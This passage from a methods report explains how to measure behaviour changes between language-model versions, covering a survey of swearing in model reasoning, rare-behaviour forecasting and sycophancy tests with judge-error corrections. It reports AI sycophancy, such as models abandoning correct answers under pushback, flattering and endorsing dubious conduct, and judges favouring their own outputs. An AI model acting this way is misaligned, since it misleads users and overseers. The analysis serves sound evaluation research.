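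Zeros are also a problem for the log ratio, because a rise from 0 to any other number is infinite. Adding a constant to both counts avoids this, as do the background counts in log-odds with a prior, but the ranking then depends on the constant. In this invented example, the corpora are the same size, and the last four columns show the log ratio with different constants.

| Word | Old | New | Add 0.5 | Add 1 | Add 5 | Add 10 |
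|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gremlin | 0 | 4 | 3.17 | 2.32 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| candidly | 5 | 25 | 2.21 | 2.12 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| honestly | 200 | 600 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.54 |

"Gremlin" has the largest rise with a constant of 0.5 or 1, but a constant of 10 reverses the whole order. A constant of 0.01 would give "gremlin" a log ratio of 8.6, which looks like a 400-fold rise, even though the exact p-value for 0 against 4 is 0.125. The analyst should choose the constant before looking at the ranking and report the raw counts. If the corpora differ in size, the constant for each should be proportional to its size, because an equal constant raises the rate more in the smaller corpus.

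### The 102-model swearing survey

After finding swear words in the reasoning of Inkling 2 Small, Vals AI searched for them in other models. Its *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?*, published on 11 November 2026, covers 200,353 runs by 102 models on 21 benchmarks. The company searched every run on seven public benchmarks and each model's first pass on the other 14, most of which are private. As before, it searched only the models' reasoning and messages.

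Fourteen models swore at least once.

| Model | Runs with a swear word | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 267 of 3,247 | 8.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | – | 4.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 136 | 4.5% |
| Ember-1 | 31 of 1,676 | 1.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 19 of 3,771 | 0.5% |
| Nine others | – | 0.04% to 0.4% |
| 88 others | 0 | 0% |

The lower part of this ranking means little, because the survey has too few runs to show whether the models there swear more than the 88 that did not swear. The average model had just under 2,000 runs, so one run with a swear word is about 0.05%, and the models with 0.04% to 0.06% probably swore in only one or two runs each. For one event in 2,000 runs, the exact confidence interval is 0.001% to 0.28%. A model with no events in 2,000 runs could still have a true rate of up to 0.15%.

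How often a model swears depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 133 of its 198 runs (67%) on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, but in only 134 of its other 3,049 runs (4.4%). ПРАЙМ's *ИИ начал использовать нецензурную лексику при выполнении сложных задач* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the survey, adds that the models hardly ever swore on law, tax and finance tasks. A model's overall rate therefore depends partly on how many runs it had on each benchmark.

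Results also depend on whether variants of a word are counted together. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026), a post on a linguistics blog, counts "wtf" as a variant of "fuck" and reports "fuck" as by far the most common swear word. Vals AI lists "wtf" separately. Six models wrote "fuck", only three of them in more than one run. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote "wtf" more often than "fuck". Its 1,944 uses of "wtf" are about six times the number of times Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck".

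### A strong version comparison

The best evidence of a change between versions comes from Xiaomi's models. Vals AI reports results on the same benchmarks for MiMo V2.5 Pro, released in April 2026, and its successor.

| Benchmark | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Pro | Fisher's exact test, two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 198 (0%) | 19 of 198 (9.6%) | 0.000002 |
| Code Migration | 0 of 140 (0%) | 42 of 260 (16.2%) | below 0.00000001 |

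The intervals are also far apart. On Terminal-Bench 4, V2.5 Pro's rate is probably below 1.5% and V2.6 Pro's above 6%.

These p-values assume independent runs. If the 198 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 were three attempts at each of 66 tasks, the 19 runs with swearing could come from as few as seven tasks. Seven tasks that all changed in the same direction would still give an exact paired p-value of 2 × 0.5⁷, or 0.016. The Code Migration result is harder to judge because the models had different numbers of runs, and perhaps different tasks. We also can't tell from these figures whether V2.6 Pro swears more at equal length or just writes longer reasoning. Still, a difference this large on two benchmarks is good evidence that V2.6 Pro swears more than V2.5 Pro on tasks of this kind.

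Ember-1 and Kimi K3 are another closely related pair, because the company Fireworks built Ember-1 from K3. Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its runs and K3 in 0.5%, a ratio of 3.7. Longer runs probably don't explain the gap, because Fireworks says it trained Ember-1 to use about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. A different mix of benchmarks could explain part of it, since K3 had more than twice as many runs.

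For the word "fuck" alone, the counts are small enough that it matters whether we compare occurrences or runs. Ember-1 wrote it 15 times and K3 once. If the occurrences were independent, the exact p-value would be about 0.0000002. But ten of the 15 came from a single run. The word appeared in 6 of Ember-1's 1,676 runs and 1 of K3's 3,771, and comparing those counts gives a p-value of 0.004.

### Do newer models swear more?

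TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) generalised the survey's findings to models "trained after July 2026". The survey recorded release dates, not training dates. The earliest of the 14 models that swore, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026, so its developer must have trained it before then.

The 44 models released before that day did not swear in 60,949 runs. But for 23 of them, Vals AI had fewer than 20 million characters of reasoning per model, which it considered too little to mean much. The other 21 did not swear in 38,080 runs. The newer models wrote far more, 14.6 billion characters, so they had more opportunities to swear.

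The strength of the evidence depends on whether the unit is the run or the model. Applied to runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / 38,080, or about 1 in 12,700. This limit is for the average rate across these 21 models on the tasks they did. For a claim about older models in general, each model counts as one observation. The exact upper limit for 0 of 21 is 13%, so about one older model in eight could have the habit without contradicting the data.

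"None before mid-July" is also true by construction, because the cut-off is the release date of the first model that swore. The number of models before that date is more informative. Vals AI compared the 21 older models with 37 newer ones that had as much reasoning. If all 14 models that swore are among those 37, and release date made no difference, the chance that none of the 21 older models would swear is about 0.0006.

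That calculation assumes that the 14 models are independent, but they belong to only eight families. Four are versions of DeepSeek, two are MiMo models, two are GLM models, and Ember-1 is a modified Kimi K3. Related models share training data and methods, so one decision by a developer can affect the results for several models. For two families, MiMo and Inkling, the survey identifies an older relative that did not swear. Two changes in the same direction have an exact p-value of 0.5, however many times each model was run.

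TechSpot itself mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude, faced with a broken coding challenge, wrote "fuck this". One case can't establish a rate, but it rules out the claim that models never swore before July 2026. Of the 58 models released on or after 16 July, 44 had a swearing count of zero. The survey supports a narrower claim, that several model families released since mid-July swear in their reasoning at rates that Vals AI did not find in 21 earlier models.

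The cause is unknown. Connor Frank, who wrote the report, suggested to the press that companies now train models on harder tasks, where the models get stuck more often. Wilton describes the explanation as training on longer agentic tasks. Either would fit the data, but V2.5 Pro and V2.6 Pro may differ in many other ways. To test the explanation, researchers would need to train two copies of one model identically except for the length or difficulty of the tasks.

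### Does swearing signal failure?

According to TechSpot, runs with profanity succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. The 12% appears to be based on 33 runs. Vals AI reports that, excluding Inkling 2 Small, models wrote "fuck" in 33 graded runs, of which 29 failed and 4 (12.1%) succeeded. The Wilson interval is 5% to 27%, so the rate is imprecise but very probably below 39%.

The 39% is a poor baseline, though, because it covers all models on all benchmarks, while most of the 33 runs came from one model. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote the word in 27 runs, 13 of them on ProgramBench, and the other four models wrote it in nine. Only three of these 36 runs were ungraded, so at least 24 of the 33 graded runs came from MiMo V2.6 Pro. The comparison also includes only runs with one particular word. MiMo V2.6 Pro alone had 267 runs with some swear word, and their success rate could be quite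 different.

Inkling 2 Small allows a better comparison because both of its failure rates, 46 of 48 runs with the word and about 75% overall, come from the same model. If runs failed independently at a rate of 75%, 46 or more out of 48 would fail about once in 7,000 times. Swearing and failure are clearly associated.

Swearing fails to predict most failures, though, because 96% of the model's failed runs contained none. The figures from Vals AI imply roughly 1,150 failures in 1,530 graded runs. Without the 48 runs that contained the word, the failure rate would be about 74%, almost the same as the overall rate. Swearing is therefore a fairly reliable but rare sign of failure. It also tended to come late for Inkling 2 Small, which wrote "fuck" in 112 steps, 95 of them in the second half of a run. For MiMo V2.6 Pro, 24 of 35 such steps were in the first half, which would leave more time to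 intervene if swearing also predicted failure for that model on a given benchmark.

The association between swearing and failure doesn't show that swearing causes failure. Long runs contain more swearing and plausibly fail more often, so length could produce the whole association, as in this invented example.

| Runs | Number | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no swearing | 400 | 240 | 60% |
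| Long, no swearing | 260 | 247 | 95% |
| Long, with swearing | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| All | 700 | 525 | 75% |

Runs with swearing fail 95% of the time, compared with 75% for all runs, but long runs fail equally often with or without swearing. Vals AI does not report failure rates by length, so readers cannot make this comparison from its published figures. Even a difference in failure rates between runs of equal length would not show that swearing causes failure, because getting stuck may cause both.

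The same gap undermines TechSpot's remark that the results show no sign of swearing helping models the way some studies have found it helps people. To test this, a researcher would need to compare equally stuck runs with and without swearing. They could randomly add an instruction not to swear to half the attempts at each task and compare the success rates. The instruction might change other behaviour too, so the experiment would measure the effect of the instruction, not necessarily of swearing itself.

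### Behaviours too rare to sample

For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses, an analyst needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate between versions at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs about 2.3 million responses from each version, enough to expect about 23 events from the old one and 46 from the new one. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates with fewer responses, but these methods require further assumptions.

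Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a prompt can be risky even if its first response is harmless. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. The analyst can estimate this by sampling the prompt many times or, for a fixed piece of text, calculate it from the model's token probabilities. The method then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts:

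1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% each have a probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so it is divided by 1.5. The straight line implies the same division for every further tenfold increase in rarity. For the riskiest prompt in 100,000, −ln p would be about 4.1 and p about 1.7%, far higher than for any prompt in the test set.

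The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as those in real use, and that the extreme tail of the scores follows the pattern typical of a Gumbel distribution. With only ten points on the line, an unlucky sample can shift the forecast considerably. A small test set also may not reach the part of the tail where the pattern holds.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% with 900 test prompts and 90,000 in use. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler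 one based on a log-normal distribution did so 72% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model produces a specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability that it gives any useful answer.

A company could use such a forecast to decide whether a risk needs attention before release. It can also combine the forecasts for all prompts, since many tiny risks add up. If each of a million prompts has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But forecasts that are off by a factor of ten are too imprecise to support a claim that a new version misbehaves twice as often as the old one.

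RareTrap, from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measures a small probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of a response. The program sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It makes small random changes to these prompts and accepts a change only if the response stays above the length that the 100 had reached. This gives a new set of 1,000, from which the program again keeps the top 100, and so on until enough responses pass the target length. Each completed round contributes a factor of 0.1:

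p = 0.1^(rounds) × (share of the last set that reaches the target)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally the target of 20,000. After three rounds, the estimated probability of reaching the target was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one case.

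To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four cases and compared it with plain sampling. In every case, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they tested. Ties between responses, such as several of exactly the same length, can bias the result. The method also treats a prompt's response as fixed, which was true for the ten open-weight models in the study but not for the two commercial models, whose answers varied.

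RareTrap's main limitation is its prompts. It builds them from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a small second model, so that each prompt has a known probability. The prompts are 40-token strings that hardly resemble users' questions, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the second model could change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extremely repetitive output was 5.0% with one second model and 0.09% with another.

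Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as controlled measurements, not as rates in real use. Two versions can be compared if both are tested on prompts built with the same second model, and repeating the procedure shows how much each estimate varies. RareTrap would suit loops like the ones that produced most of Inkling 2 Small's swear words, because repetition comes in degrees. It would be less suited to a single swear word, which has no intermediate cut-offs for the program to use.

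## Measuring sycophancy with rated responses

Sycophancy has no fixed wording to search for, so a person or a judge model has to rate the responses. The ratings are hard to interpret unless everyone knows which behaviour they describe.

### Several behaviours under one name

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for at least four behaviours, and raters need a different question for each.

| Behaviour | Example | Question for the rater |
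|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | The user insists that 17 × 6 is 112, and the model apologises and agrees | Did the answer change from right to wrong? |
| Agreeing with an opinion | The model supports rent control if the user does and opposes it if the user does | Which side does the response take? |
| Endorsing conduct | The model tells a user that they were right to read a partner's messages | Does the response approve of the action? |
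| Praise | The model calls a clumsy first draft brilliant | Does the work deserve the praise? |

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person. They also sorted them by whether the model does so explicitly, as with open agreement or flattery, or implicitly, through framing, tone or what it leaves out. The table shows how many papers covered each combination. Some papers covered several combinations.

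| | Position: facts and logic | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Giving up a correct answer is by far the most studied behaviour, and it is the easiest to score because the right answer is known. Only one paper covered implicit deference to a user's abilities, such as holding a beginner's essay to a lower standard without saying so. A new model version that stopped praising weak essays but also stopped mentioning their faults would therefore look better on most existing tests.

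The same researchers surveyed 106 experts. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. They broadly agreed that siding with the user's position is sycophantic, whether a model does it openly or by selective framing. When the behaviour was directed at the user as a person, they reliably counted only explicit forms such as flattery, not softened feedback or a deferential tone. Instructions to raters should therefore describe the behaviour and avoid the word "sycophantic".

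Tests of different behaviours can rank models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to rebuttals on factual questions, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how far models validate people who ask for advice. Similarly, OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both can be true if the changes affected behaviours that ELEPHANT does not measure.

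### A questionnaire for conversations without a right answer

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbot conversations about personal and moral problems. Raters read a conversation and score their agreement with eight statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Data from 877 participants in three studies suggested that the statements measure three related things.

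| Factor | What the statements cover |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint; disagreeing with the user (reversed); questioning the user's assumptions (reversed) |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery; eagerness to please; trying to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation; excitement about engaging with the user |

Strongly agreeing with a reversed statement lowers the score. The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, so the overall score can hide changes in individual factors. For example, an old version might score 4.0 for agreement, 3.0 for obsequiousness and 3.0 for excitement, and a new one 3.4, 3.0 and 3.9. Both versions would average 3.375 over the eight statements, even though the new one challenges users more and sounds more enthusiastic. Participants tended to view excitement favourably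 and obsequiousness unfavourably, so users might notice a difference that doesn't appear in the overall score.

The scale also doesn't measure whether agreement was justified. A chatbot gets the same score for that statement whether the user it supports is right or wrong. This matters less if both versions answer the same prompts, because users are then right equally often in both corpora.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models fill in the questionnaire. The models' ratings separated sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones on all three factors. But the chatbots differed greatly because the researchers had instructed them either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Two successive versions of a commercial model may differ much less, and this test does not show that a language model acting as judge could tell them apart.

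### How the trend depends on the measure

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. The models came from eight developers, who released them between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou used the same set-up on every model, fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date, and compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

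e = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper, and an e of 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counted as "expired" if e was 0.2 or less. For example, if a paper reported that models abandoned 40% of their correct answers under pressure, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 8%.

By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. Of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception, 6 had expired. One expired finding was that models abandon correct answers when challenged. One that had become stronger was that models adjust their praise to the user's preferences, for example by judging a poem more favourably when the user likes it.

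The Russian magazine TechInsider reported the study in November 2026 under a headline that translates as "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more". The article's summary lists agreeing with the user among the flaws that had become worse. The finding about praise partly supports the headline, but the summary is too broad. Giving in to a challenge is also a way of agreeing with the user, and that had largely disappeared.

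Even for praise, the headline doesn't necessarily follow, because the effect of the user's preference is a difference between two conditions. Suppose an old model praises 60% of poems that users say they like and 40% of those they say they dislike, while a new model praises 60% and 20%. The effect has doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points, but the new model praises fewer poems overall because it has become more willing to criticise those the user dislikes.

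Queen and Zou point out that a finding can "expire" even if the effect remains strong in some individual models, because the trend line describes the group. If the later models were also larger, part of the trend could be due to size. An expired finding means only that newer models usually pass the original test, and recent models still often gave in to the persistent simulated user in SPINE.

Summaries also differ on the time scale. In the blog post *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) says that most claims fail within "a few months" of publication. TechInsider gives an average of about 16 months for the findings that expired.

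Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a third kind of measure and got a different result from the other two. They tested whether a model favours the option the user is already leaning towards. For each of 30 decisions, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to give to a stranger, they wrote two opening messages, one for each leaning. They sent these 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, in addition to the model in their main experiment, and found no trend of increasing sycophancy over time.

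This result is compatible with Queen and Zou's because it concerns first replies to people who are undecided between two options, not whether models give in to pushback. So the claim that models flatter more and more is partly supported for one kind of praise, wrong for abandoning correct answers in the original tests, and unsupported for first replies to people making a decision.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, the baseline chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the choices of participants with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together among those who talked to it than among those who had no chat. A rise in rated sycophancy is therefore not by itself evidence that users make more extreme decisions.

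### What a changed answer can mean

In many sycophancy tests, the tester asks a model questions, pushes back on its answers and reports the flip rate, the share of answers that the model changes. The model may change an answer because it gives in to the pushback, but it may also have rechecked its work and found a mistake, or it may be unsure and answer differently each time it is asked.

Random changes can be common. If a model calls an action acceptable in 80% of its answers and wrong in 20%, two independent answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In a conversation, the model can see its earlier answer and usually changes it less often. But *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers to hard arithmetic questions when nobody had objected.

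Their remedy is to run every test with and without the objection. A program replays the question, the model's answer and a one-line objection, then asks for a final answer in a fixed form. The control omits the objection but is otherwise identical. The effect of the objection is the difference between the two flip rates.

In this invented example, the new version has a lower flip rate, but pushback affects it twice as much:

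| | Flip rate with pushback | Flip rate without pushback | Effect of pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| New version | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

For opinions, a similar control is to put the same question to the model from users with opposite views. If a model supports a policy in 80% of its replies to supporters and 70% of its replies to opponents, most of its support is its default, and only 10 points depend on the user's view. An analyst who tested only supporters could mistake all 80% for sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's pairs of opening messages provide this control.

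As a further check, the analyst can use questions with known answers and push back on both right and wrong answers. Suppose the old version gives up 30% of its correct answers when a user wrongly objects, and corrects 90% of its mistakes when a user rightly objects. The new version gives up 10% and corrects 40%. A test with only mistaken objections would show a large improvement, even though the new version is much worse at accepting valid corrections.

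Huang and Zhang found that real models differ in this respect. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers under pushback more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer and by 65 when the user only expressed doubt. Under most kinds of pushback, between 70% and 91% of its replies showed new calculations, compared with 15% in the control, and most of these ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

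### The wording of the pushback

Huang and Zhang also tested eleven models on 240 short stories in which the narrator does something that may be wrong. Each model gave a verdict, and the user then replied with one of nine lines. Some lines stated the opposite verdict, while others challenged the model without taking a side. The table shows how many percentage points each type of line added to the flip rate of four models.

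| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly challenges the answer without giving a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the effect of pushback rose by 23 points when the pushback was an opposing verdict, but fell by 11 points when it was a mild challenge. Both results are correct, but neither supports a general claim that Sonnet became more or less sycophantic.

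The pattern extended beyond the Sonnet models. Across ten models, rankings based on different strengths of opposing opinion agreed well with each other (average correlation 0.82), as did rankings based on different challenges (0.88). The average correlation between opinion-based and challenge-based rankings was −0.01, so a model's rank on one type of line did almost nothing to predict its rank on the other. The separation was still clear when the researchers repeated the test with 80 new stories and reworded lines.

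In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) at first seem to find the opposite, that wording hardly matters. They had eight models answer 200 questions, and then a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, either just repeating it or adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. In 84% of the conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer, it had first done so right after the first push.

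In Yang and colleagues' study, the user always named an answer and only the rhetoric around it changed, while Huang and Zhang varied whether the user named an answer at all. Together, the results suggest that an analyst should test opposing answers and open challenges separately, and can spend less effort on the rhetoric, as long as both model versions receive the same wording.

The form of the final question also matters. Huang and Zhang asked models "Was the action wrong?" in some replays and "Was it acceptable?" in others. A consistent model would say yes to one question as often as it says no to the other, so the two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%. Under pressure, the total often fell, which means models leaned towards "no" whichever question they got. The largest shift was 26.4 percentage points, for Sonnet 4.6. A test that asked only "Was the action wrong?" would count some of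 this lean as a change of verdict to "acceptable". Asking both questions and averaging the results removes much of the problem, though not all of it if the rate of "yes" to one question is already close to 0% or 100%.

### Which questions the test contains

Yang and colleagues found that the type of question explained much more of the variation in yielding than either the model or the style of pressure.

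| Type of question | Conversations in which models adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Facts that are easy to look up | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Quantities that nobody can know exactly | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles where several clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

These rates exclude conversations in which the model endorsed the user's position before any pressure. A test split equally between easy facts and personal choices would give an overall rate of 39%, which matches neither type's rate. The analyst should therefore report a rate for each type.

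Models sometimes yield because they can't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues judged whether a model could usually solve each hard puzzle from its first answers in the other conversations about that puzzle. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) about puzzles they could usually solve, and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) about puzzles they usually couldn't. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer on them. Better logic alone could therefore lower a model's flip rate, as better factual knowledge could in SPINE. To test whether a new version resists pressure better, the analyst can compare the versions on questions that both answer correctly before any pressure.

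Uncertainty has a similar effect on moral questions. In Huang and Zhang's study, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which Sonnet 5 changed its verdict by 25.5 percentage points over the control across all stories, and by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its own answers had been most divided. Suppose that pushback adds 10 points to the flip rate on questions where a model is certain and 60 points where it is unsure. If an old version is unsure about 10% of the questions and a new one about 20%, the overall effect of pushback rises from 15 to 20 points, even though both versions respond identically at each level of certainty.

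Here each version determines its own mix of certainty levels, so reweighting would hide part of the change that users experience. It is better to report the effect at each level of certainty, the share of questions at each level, and the total effect.

### Correcting for judge error

Identifying praise, endorsement or agreement in ordinary prose requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. Huang and Zhang did not need one for their verdicts because a program can read a fixed last line such as "FINAL: wrong".

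Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy on a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of sycophantic responses that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

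Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and flags 24% of the old version's responses and 30% of the new one's. The true rates are then

old: (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 12%

new: (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 20%

The judge's errors make both measured rates too high and the change between them too small. The true rate rose by 8 percentage points, an increase of two thirds, but the measured rate rose by only 6 points, an increase of a quarter.

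This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. A new version may have a warmer style, and a judge may mistake warmth for sycophancy. If that lowers the specificity to 0.80 while the true rate stays at 12%, the observed rate becomes

0.90 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.88 = 28.4%

The analyst would see a rise from 24% to 28.4% even though sycophancy had not changed. Correcting with the old specificity would not help much, because it would give a true rate of 17.9% for the new version. A judge's preference for longer answers can cause the same problem if the new version writes more.

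The correction also depends on how precisely the analyst knows the judge's accuracy. If the specificity of 0.85 comes from 100 responses that people labelled non-sycophantic, its 95% Wilson interval is 0.77 to 0.91. With an observed rate of 24%, these limits correspond to true rates of 1% and 18%. Having the judge rate more responses does not reduce this uncertainty. Even if the accuracy were known exactly, dividing by 0.75 would widen the rate's confidence interval by a third.

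Specificity matters most for rare behaviours. If only 1% of responses are sycophantic, this judge will flag 15.8% of all responses, and about 94% of those flags will be false alarms. The formula can even give a negative rate, such as −4% for an observed rate of 12%. This usually means that the judge is more specific on these responses than on those used to measure its accuracy.

### Checking the judge against people

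To check a model judge, people have to label a sample of the responses it labelled. Yang and colleagues had two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, label every reply, and based their main results only on the replies where the two agreed. Three human annotators, who did not know the judges' labels or the purpose of the study, then labelled 180 replies, plus 20 repeats to test the annotators' consistency.

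The judges had agreed on 120 of these replies. They had flagged 56 as adopting the user's answer, and a majority of the annotators agreed with 54 of those flags. The annotators found no cases that the judges had missed. That implies a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97% (64 of 66), though with so few replies the interval for specificity runs from 90% to 99%.

Both false alarms concerned personal choices, where a reply such as "it is your call, go ahead" can be read as permission or as a recommendation. On easily checked facts, the judges found an adoption rate of only 1.3%, so the false-alarm rate can't have been much higher. A judge's accuracy can therefore vary between behaviours, so an analyst who measures it on factual questions should not use the result to correct a rate for praise or personal advice.

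The judges had disagreed on the other 60 replies. The human majority agreed with Opus 5 on 29 of them and with GPT-5.6 Sol on 27, so neither judge was clearly better. The annotators also disagreed more among themselves on these replies, with a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.79 on all 180.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

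Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Percentage agreement can mislead when a behaviour is rare. If 50 of 1,000 responses are sycophantic, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human rater 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

Pooling several behaviours can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.9 for whether a model gave up a correct answer and 0.3 for whether its praise was deserved. A single figure for both might look acceptable, although the judge is of little use for praise. The analyst should calculate the judge's kappa separately for each behaviour, along with the kappa between human raters. If the raters can't agree on whether praise was deserved, their labels are a weak standard for any judge, and the question probably needs a clearer definition.

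A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still give a wrong comparison between versions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of human research assistants, both within and across decisions, which is good evidence that the judge tracks the right quality. But if a judge rated every response from a new version half a point too high, the correlation could stay high even though the new version's average would be half a point too high. To detect this, people need to label responses from both versions without knowing which version wrote them, and the analyst has to calculate the judge's errors separately for each version.

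The choice of judge can also affect the ratings. Judges' preference for their own outputs was one of the three findings that had become stronger in Queen and Zou's study. Yang and colleagues found no such favouritism. In 30 cases where the judges disagreed about a model from one of their own developers, that developer's judge was stricter 24 times. Perhaps a judge favours its own text when it compares the quality of two answers, but not when it only decides whether a reply adopts a given position. Either way, a second judge from another developer makes such a bias easier to notice.

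### Keeping the judge the same

A provider can update a judge just as it can update the model under study, so the analyst should use a dated version, save the instructions, and keep the settings fixed. The analyst can also have the judge regularly re-rate a small set of responses with human labels, since a change in those ratings means the judge has changed.

If a new judge is unavoidable, it has to rate the old outputs too. Suppose the original judge flagged 24% of the old version's responses, and the new judge flags 16% of those same responses and 20% of the new version's. The rate rose by 4 points when the same judge rated both versions, but comparing the new judge's 20% with the original judge's 24% would show a 4-point fall. Analysts can re-score old responses only if they saved the full text and not just the ratings. They also need to check the new judge against human labels, since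 the old judge's accuracy doesn't carry over to it.

### Combining human and judge labels

Human labels are accurate but expensive, while a judge can rate every response. Statisticians have methods, including one called prediction-powered inference, that use both. For each version, people label a random sample, the judge labels everything, and the estimate is

rate = H + w × (J_all − J_sample)

H is the human rate in the sample, J_sample is the judge's rate in the same sample, and J_all is the judge's rate over all responses. The last part of the formula corrects for an unlucky sample. If the judge flags a larger share of responses in the sample than overall, the sample probably contains too many sycophantic ones, and the correction lowers the estimate.

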